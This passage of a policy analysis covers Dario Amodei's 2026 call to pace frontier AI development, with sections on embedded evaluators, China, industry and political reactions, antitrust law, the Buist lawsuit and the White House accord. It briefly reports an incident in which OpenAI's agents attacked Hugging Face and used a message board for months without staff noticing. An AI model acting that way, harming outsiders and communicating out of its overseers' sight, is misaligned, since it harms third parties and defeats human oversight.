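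According to The Indian Express, he wanted the time for labs to operate more carefully, align models with human values, learn to interpret what happens inside them, and test them more thoroughly. He added that the public needed time to decide how to use the technology. These are sensible uses of a year, but a lab could spend a year on all of them without learning how to control the next model. The September essay also didn't specify how much slower labs should go.

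Amodei said the plan's three steps need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic could take the first step, admitting outside evaluators, by itself. The second, an agreement among labs in democratic countries, needed government help, partly because competition law might bar the labs from agreeing to slow down. The third, agreements with authoritarian states, was a matter for governments.

### What embedded evaluators can check

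Amodei's evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as a lab's own risk team. They would report incidents and check whether the lab followed its stated safety practices. They would also study how the lab trained its models, because someone who tests only the finished model can't see what went wrong earlier. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the message board its models had been using for months, although OpenAI's own staff did not.

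Anthropic put the idea into practice in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that had investigated the July attack, received office space, hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

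In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said six evaluators can't read everything a frontier lab produces. He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reports. Large banks, which Amodei had cited as a precedent, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

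The columnist Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, thinks the comparison to bank examiners fails because examiners work for the government, while a lab chooses and invites its own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. That tie is indirect, but the magazine also says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as another evaluator. A contract that large gives Accenture a much more obvious reason to be lenient.

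The pace of development is the hardest thing to check. On ChinaTalk's podcast, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he preferred the word "pacing" to "pause". An evaluator with good access could confirm that a lab had waited a set number of days before using a new model for research. Confirming that a lab was improving its models at half its previous speed would be far harder, because there is no agreed unit of improvement.

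Evaluators would therefore help with only part of the prisoner's dilemma. They raise the chance of catching a lab that breaks a promise, but the only penalty they can impose is bad publicity. They also need a specific promise to check against, and in September no lab had promised to keep to any particular speed.

### The conditions on China

Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the Americans slowed by more than that. Berkowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

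Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, but ChinaTalk roughly estimated the American lead at little more than half a year. If that was right, democracies acting alone could not slow down by even one year without losing their lead, unless they first made their models harder to copy. This helps to explain why Amodei wanted to slow American labs and widen their lead at the same time. He asked for export controls, measures against theft and distillation, and action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of overseas data centres.

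He also argued that a wider US lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits with China later. That is hard to reconcile with his fear of a disaster within 6 to 12 months. If the danger is that close, Washington can't wait for a wider lead and would have to start talks with the one it already has.

Amodei described four levels of agreement between governments, from easiest to hardest:

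1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A full pause, which would be extremely hard to verify.

His speed limit drew on Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Huamani and Chan quote his claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Sinha replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He thinks a better guide is the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed them underground.

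Sinha's other criticism comes from a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In it, a leader and a laggard each decide whether to pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. The possible results are:

| Name in the model | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
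| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other won't |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up |

Amodei's plan assumes Subversion and tries to stop the laggard by restricting its chips. According to Sinha, Subversion ends in the model when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a shortage of chips doesn't make it more afraid. He notes that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. A two-player model can't show what Chinese leaders believe, but the criticism has some merit. The United States would lose little by sharing evidence about the July attack, and doing so might persuade Beijing that a race is dangerous for China too.

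### Who agreed to what

The heads of three rival labs praised the essay within nine hours of its publication. Altman went furthest, writing "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. The next day he welcomed a federal framework for AI safety but said labs could start work without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

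Musk wrote only "Dario is right", but his support was a surprise because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown that summer, though he had signed the 2023 pause letter. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that he also had a commercial connection to Amodei, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

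Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were not among the three. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, each called President Trump in August to stop a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. If that account is correct, Musk endorsed a general argument in September after opposing a specific institution in August.

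| | Slower development | Embedded evaluators | A stated speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | Proposed it | Committed | None in September |
| **Altman** | Agreed | Committed | None |
| **Musk** | Agreed in three words | Nothing specific | None |
| **Hassabis** | Agreed with the direction | Nothing specific | None |
| **Zuckerberg, Huang** | Not among the endorsers | Reportedly opposed a self-regulatory body | None |

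Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* is right that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown gives up nothing until someone specifies how large it should be. These executives can all sincerely favour slower development and still disagree about every number in an agreement. The only real concession that weekend was the promise to admit evaluators, which only two companies made.

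### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the idea almost immediately. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Trump said in Ireland that a slowdown would give China an advantage, and that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for fears about AI. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

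Sinha says the economist George Stigler had long before explained why industries ask for regulation, arguing that they usually obtain it for their own benefit. But this explanation helps only Trump's side of the argument, since it suggests that the labs expected to profit from the rules they requested.

According to Alberto, Altman replied indirectly that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The refusal seriously damaged the plan. Labs could still admit evaluators on their own, but Amodei needed Washington's support for the riskier forms of coordination among labs, and only a government could negotiate with Beijing.

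### Money and market power

Many critics thought the call was a way to sell shares. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a stock market listing. Sinha says investors expected the listing to value the company at more than $2 trillion. A warning that a company's product is almost too powerful could attract investors as well as frighten them.

Altman replied that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be "an ill-advised moment" with so much safety work to do, as Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reports. He may have given up very little, since OpenAI's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in the autumn. Neither decision is much evidence of whether the companies were sincere. Berkowitz gives a simpler commercial motive, which is that calling for a slowdown may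 have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI outright.

The charge that pacing protects the leading firms doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Il Foglio describes the plan as a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden it can easily bear and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. Il Foglio also uses a phrase from the economics of regulation, "bootleggers and Baptists", for the alliance between people who want a rule on principle and people who profit from it, and argues that Anthropic belongs to both groups.

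The American Conservative predicts that compliance costs will crush new companies and says open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawmakers and smaller firms had similar doubts about an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Amodei wants regulation to cover all American frontier companies because some won't cooperate voluntarily. Sinha takes the charge of regulatory capture seriously but also sees a weakness in it, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

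The effect on competition depends on what kind of rule a government adopts. Requiring an expensive certificate for every powerful model would burden newcomers most and could preserve the current ranking of companies. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would mainly hold back the leading companies, and others could use the time to catch up. The September plan had elements of both, since it asked for common standards as well as limits on speed, and critics could reasonably wait to see which would be adopted.

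David Sacks, a former Trump official, said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without anyone's permission. If they didn't do so voluntarily, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was just "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. He also argued that the threat of lawsuits already gives companies a reason to keep their models under control. Two chief executives said that customers would abandon agents that misbehaved.

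The argument about customers fits the July attack poorly, because the agents harmed outside companies, which can't protect themselves by switching suppliers. Lawsuits would work better, since a court can make OpenAI pay for the damage. But courts act after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

### Too little for some, too much for others

Safety-minded critics thought the plan would leave most of the danger in place. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. After Amodei's second essay in November, he decided in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that 50 had been too generous and changed the figure to 85.

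The comparison assumes that slowing down does nothing to clear the fog. Amodei argues that it does, because it gives researchers time to learn from today's models how to make the next ones safer. If he is right, a year of slower progress is valuable even if development never stops. If the important dangers appear only in models that don't exist yet, researchers will learn much less from the extra year, and Häggström's conclusion is hard to avoid. Amodei also believes that stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that objection applies only if one side stops alone.

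Others pointed to what Anthropic was doing. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the company's decision to drop its earlier promise to pause, among other things. Amodei answered with his own list, which included strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz, who discusses Amodei's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal. They are evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety, but most didn't slow the development of its models.

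Sacks and other American hawks objected that China had no such qualms and would catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Someone who believes that will accept almost any risk of an accident to stay ahead, and so will find few agreements worth signing. Amodei answered that the United States would never slow by more than its lead, but nobody can be sure how large that lead is, and a hawk would want to keep all of it.

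The plan was unattractive in China because it protected that lead. The Global Times accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies" and of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI. The newspaper had grounds for suspicion, because under the plan companies in democracies would agree on standards before anyone consulted Beijing. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind among Chinese labs.

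### Slowing down without a deal

OpenAI had already shown that a lab can pause work on its own. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and slowed other work. In November, when Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the delay was due to last until January.

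| | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Occasion** | Its own agents' attack on Hugging Face | Amodei's proposals for a law on pacing |
| **Scope** | Reinforcement learning, work on GPT-6 Astra and its largest planned training run | Early training of its next model, and general releases of new advanced models |
| **Length** | A little over two weeks for Astra's training | At least six weeks for the training delay |
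| **Resumption** | Astra's training resumed before the model's limited release, while the largest run waited for new safeguards | Planned for January |

The pause in Astra's training didn't delay OpenAI much. It ended before the company released the model to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer while it put new safeguards in place. Investors seem to have taken Anthropic's delay calmly. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and other limits, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

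Sacks was right that a lab can stop for a few weeks without a deal, particularly after a frightening failure of its own. But both pauses were short compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Anthropic's trial waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every lab. By that measure, he was willing to slow down four to six times as much if his rivals had to do the same.

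## Whether competing labs may lawfully agree to slow down

A lab can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but if it agrees with its rivals to slow down, its customers can sue and prosecutors can in principle bring criminal charges. The labs argue for slowing down on the grounds that competition is making their products dangerous, while American law assumes that competition makes products better.

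### How the Sherman Act treats a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, which they identify by two methods.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court won't ask whether they did any harm or had a good motive. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, if the restriction serves no wider joint project. Holland & Knight cite a 1990 case about lawyers in Washington, D.C., who together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defence for the poor, but the Supreme Court still found the boycott illegal *per se*.

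Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefit.

Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because output includes the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity. In a 1984 case about college football broadcasts, the Supreme Court called limits on price and output "the paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act forbids. The labs could answer that they would serve as many customers as before and restrict only how fast their models improve. Courts have seen far fewer agreements about innovation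 than about prices, so a judge might accept that answer and apply the rule of reason. But the labs would then have to show that the agreement benefits competition, and it isn't obvious that a lower risk of catastrophe counts as such a benefit.

### The engineers who feared low bids

The Supreme Court considered a safety argument much like the labs' in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, who designed bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. A client who disliked the fee could choose another engineer, but could not compare prices before choosing.

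The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted it had the rule and said the rule protected the public. It argued that engineers who competed on price would bid too low and then cut corners, and buildings might collapse. The trial judge found the rule illegal without deciding whether any of this was true.

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge didn't need to decide whether competitive bidding by engineers would endanger the public. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason asks whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress had already settled that question in the Sherman Act. An exception for dangerous goods and services, he wrote, would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". All eight justices who took part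 found the society's rule against competitive bidding illegal.

The society was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each engineer cuts corners because the others do. That is also the labs' best argument for acting together, and *Professional Engineers* comes close to ruling it out. The labs have better evidence, since they can point to a real attack by OpenAI's agents, while the society relied mostly on a prediction. But that wouldn't necessarily help them, because Stevens did not reject the prediction for being weak. He said that people who think competition is too dangerous in their industry should take the argument to Congress. The Supreme Court repeated the principle in 2021, in a case about payments to college athletes.

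The labs could still try to distinguish their case. The engineers' ban applied to every job, however simple, whereas an agreement on AI could cover only models with a specific dangerous capability. Stevens also left room for professional rules that help competition work. A common standard could do this by letting careful labs charge for their care if customers can't otherwise tell a safe model from an unsafe one. But this argument works best for faults that hurt the buyer. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the July attack, and a standard that protects bystanders doesn't obviously improve the market for buyers.

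### The carmakers and the smog

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for agreeing not to compete over pollution controls. The industry had set up a joint research programme in the 1950s, when Los Angeles had severe smog, and the companies shared their patents on control devices royalty-free. They presented this as public-spirited cooperation.

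The government alleged that the programme protected each company from being outdone by the others. According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. They allegedly waited until the 1963 models to install a device for engine fumes nationwide, although they could have done so at least a year earlier, and tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. After California approved devices from four outside manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers found that they could have their own ready for 1966.

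The companies settled that autumn before trial, without admitting anything. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from jointly restraining the development or installation of pollution controls. It also limited their exchange of confidential information and their joint statements to regulators about emission standards, and required them to license existing patents for the devices royalty-free. No court ruled on the allegations, so the decree has much less legal authority than *Professional Engineers*.

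The facts are closer to AI, though, because the alleged agreement concerned the timing of technical improvements instead of prices. A judge might have more sympathy for the labs, because they would be delaying capabilities that might make their product more dangerous, while the carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that made theirs safer. But under either agreement, competitors would decide together, rather than separately, when to improve their products.

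The smog case is also a reason to worry about agreements that look purely beneficial. If the leading labs agree on common safeguards, each has less reason to do better than the others. The agreed minimum can become the most that any lab does, and outsiders may not notice unless someone like the four device makers shows that more was possible.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on tank sizes for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. By doing so, the three companies avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement.

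European law can also reach coordination that falls short of an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 discussion of pricing software, the European Commission's acting competition chief confirmed that evidence of concerted practices or information exchange is enough. The Commission doesn't appear to have said publicly how it would treat a slowdown among AI labs. EU law does allow some restrictive agreements that bring technical progress and share the benefits with consumers, so the labs could argue that safer models count.

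### From incident reports to speed limits

Coordination between competing labs can range from a phone call about a security flaw to a cap on the next training run, and the legal risk grows as it gets closer to a cap.

Sharing incident data is the safest form of cooperation. A legal analysis on Mondaq compares it to a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI could tell its rivals which flaws its agents had exploited in July and which warning signs its staff had missed, but it should leave out its release dates and training budget. Leaving out competitive details can be hard when the incident involves an unreleased model, since a full account of what the agents did would also reveal how capable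 the next product is. An outside body could collect the reports and remove such details.

**Common tests** carry somewhat more risk. Labs could agree on how to measure whether a model can break into computers, as long as each decides for itself what to do with the result. Standards bodies do similar work in many industries. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks such a body could address AI safety within existing law. Another warns that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that keep competitors out.

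The Supreme Court dealt with an example in 1988. A private association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and they won 394 to 390. The Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. It said private standard-setting can benefit consumers if it rests on expert judgement and the procedure keeps out people with a stake in blocking competition. Leading labs that designed tests only they could afford to pass would invite the same complaint, particularly from developers of open-weight models.

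**A shared release condition** goes further because it stops a company from selling a model until the condition is met. Holland & Knight give the example of a capability checkpoint that requires a developer to obtain certain alignment certificates before releasing or further developing a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate. The labs could defend a narrow checkpoint as a quality standard, especially if independent experts set it and open it to every developer on equal terms. A court would still ask why each lab couldn't adopt the condition on its own.

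Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing would be harder to defend, because labs whose own models had passed evaluation would stop work when a rival's failed. Stopping together helps with a race, but it also makes the scheme look like a cartel.

**An agreed limit on capability growth** is the legally riskiest form of agreement. A cap on training compute or a common waiting period before using a new model for research would directly restrict how fast rivals compete. Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save such a deal if a court sees it as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition. They contrast it with joint investment in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable, which is much safer in court but does not limit how fast the labs compete.

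Labs may be able to slow down somewhat without any agreement. Antitrust law generally permits a company to watch its rivals and adjust its own conduct, even if they all end up doing the same thing. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can both pace their development without signing a contract. Embedded evaluators could make that kind of restraint more practical by publishing their findings. But if the labs also exchange private plans, a court can infer an agreement from the parallel conduct. A public promise to slow down "if others do" carries a similar risk, because a plaintiff's lawyer can call it an offer.

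### The lawful routes

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that labs have more room to work together on safety than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. That is true of research and incident reports, but the existing legal routes offer much less to labs that want to slow down.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
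|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Applicants learn whether the Justice Department intends to sue | Private and state lawsuits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research gets the rule of reason and, if notified, lower damages | Limits on each lab's own research |
| Defense Production Act | Approved agreements get a defence against antitrust claims | Anything outside the approved agreement |
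| Joint lobbying | Labs can ask for a law together | Private deals made while they wait for it |
| New statute | Whatever conduct Congress chooses | Whatever Congress leaves out |

To get a business review letter, the labs would describe a plan before carrying it out, and the Justice Department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. The process can be quick. In the spring of 2020, the antitrust agencies promised answers within a week on projects to fight Covid-19, and medical suppliers soon received a letter about distributing protective equipment. But the department can change its mind, and a letter doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general, though a judge might find it persuasive. The department would also have to be willing to write one, which seems likely for sharing information about incidents but doubtful for limiting the pace of development.

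The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began in 1984 as a law to encourage joint research, requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. Members who notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days are also liable only for actual damages, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs normally collect. If a slowdown made a monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of 10 million customers, damages would be $10 million a month if the act applied and $30 million if it didn't. However, the act generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture. Labs could use it to build a shared laboratory for studying deception in models, but it probably wouldn't cover a promise to train their own models more slowly.

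Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president, or an official acting for him, invite companies to form a voluntary agreement when conditions may directly threaten national defence. The attorney general must find that the agreement's purpose could not be achieved in a way less harmful to competition. A federal official runs the meetings, which are transcribed in full. Companies that stay within the approved agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

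In principle, this is the best existing route to a joint slowdown, since it protects against private lawsuits and keeps the government involved. But it needs an administration that regards uncontrolled AI as a threat to national defence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX". An official who shares that view could hardly make the required finding, and a court might be sceptical of the finding if they did.

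Competing labs can lobby together without anyone's approval. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt trucking companies, even though they intended that harm. Labs can therefore draft a bill to slow AI development together and urge Congress to pass it. The protection covers only genuine attempts to influence the government, so it doesn't extend to a private agreement to follow the bill's limits before it passes.

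Congress could exempt a defined set of agreements from antitrust law, or it could impose the limit itself. Labs would not need an exemption from a limit set by law, because companies that separately obey the same law haven't agreed to anything. A legal limit would also bind labs that would never have joined a voluntary deal. This is a strong reason to prefer it to an exemption, although a badly designed law can protect incumbents just as effectively as a cartel.

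### The request for an exemption

When Amodei proposed coordination among labs in September, he asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption. It would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which a waiver for conversations would not have covered.

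FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already objected in mid-September. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading labs wanted to keep competitors out. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more safety rules and permission to limit development together. His concern is reasonable, because an exemption would let the leading companies compete less while the rules kept others out. But whether the rules kept others out would depend on what they covered, since a limit on only the most capable models would mainly hold back the leaders.

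Officials from the Biden administration were no more receptive. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, wrote that existing law already dealt with dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

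Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the Antitrust Division, was more encouraging. He also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but he pointed to the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a model and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance.

These officials mostly defended the easier kinds of coordination. They are probably right that labs can share threat reports and test methods without an exemption. None of the four said rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models. Kanter's point that a lab can make a safe product by itself does not address the race between labs, which is the problem Amodei wanted to solve.

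Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November also opposed an exemption. Several wanted guidance or business review letters instead. They feared that technology would soon make a rule written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency can withdraw guidance that stops being useful. One objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, partly because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and partly because people would then demand the same treatment for other social goals. Another thought explicit coordination did need an exemption or guidance. A third argued that the major developers had proved they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and wanted regulation in advance.

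In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. That December, a Justice Department task force on AI, which Woodward helps to lead, published guidance. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging how companies supervise the AI they build or use. It doesn't appear to cover agreements between labs, and neither agency seems to have published separate guidance on pacing by early December.

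### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Customers sued before the agencies had settled the question. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs seek to represent every individual in the United States who bought a subscription to one of the four services on or after 12 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

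The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, and that subscribers are getting less for their money as a result. They want triple damages and an order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power and release dates. Each company could still decide on its own to slow down. The plaintiffs also do not object to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

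The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. They argue, as in *Professional Engineers*, that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence consists of press reports and statements by named executives, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite contacts going back to July, when employees and leaders of the labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

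The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies understood the risk and went ahead.

Lehane's statement is probably the most useful part of the complaint because it describes actual contact between rivals. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and neither Musk nor Hassabis named a speed, a date or a limit in his reply to Amodei. A 2007 Supreme Court decision requires plaintiffs to have facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. A judge could reasonably see the replies only as support for a policy idea. Documents showing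 that the labs had discussed specific timetables would make the case much stronger.

The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which consumers said Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT would similarly have to show what better model they would have had by now. That is difficult because no lab had promised a particular speed, and their proposed class starts on the day of the essay.

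SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute out of court through private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October, as Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the four companies had an agreement or whether one would be illegal.

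Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Each defendant in an antitrust conspiracy case can be liable for all of the damages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may read internal messages about safety talks. A cautious general counsel might tell a lab's safety staff to stop calling their counterparts at other labs, even about incidents that the agencies say they may discuss.

The labs also face the opposite complaint. Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, reported that on 12 November a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court. They cited the executives' predictions of catastrophe and asked the court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. If a judge ordered such a freeze, the companies would be complying with a court order rather than an agreement among themselves,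 and the plaintiffs in *Buist* would have much less to object to.

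## From the White House Accord to proposed legislation, September to December 2026

Leaders of four AI labs signed a joint document at the White House eleven days after subscribers sued the labs for allegedly agreeing to slow development. The document carried little antitrust risk because no signatory promised to slow development.

### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. No Chinese developer signed it, nor did Microsoft or Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

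The signatories wrote that each company developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
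3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

The clause about breaking into systems is an obvious response to the July attack on Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

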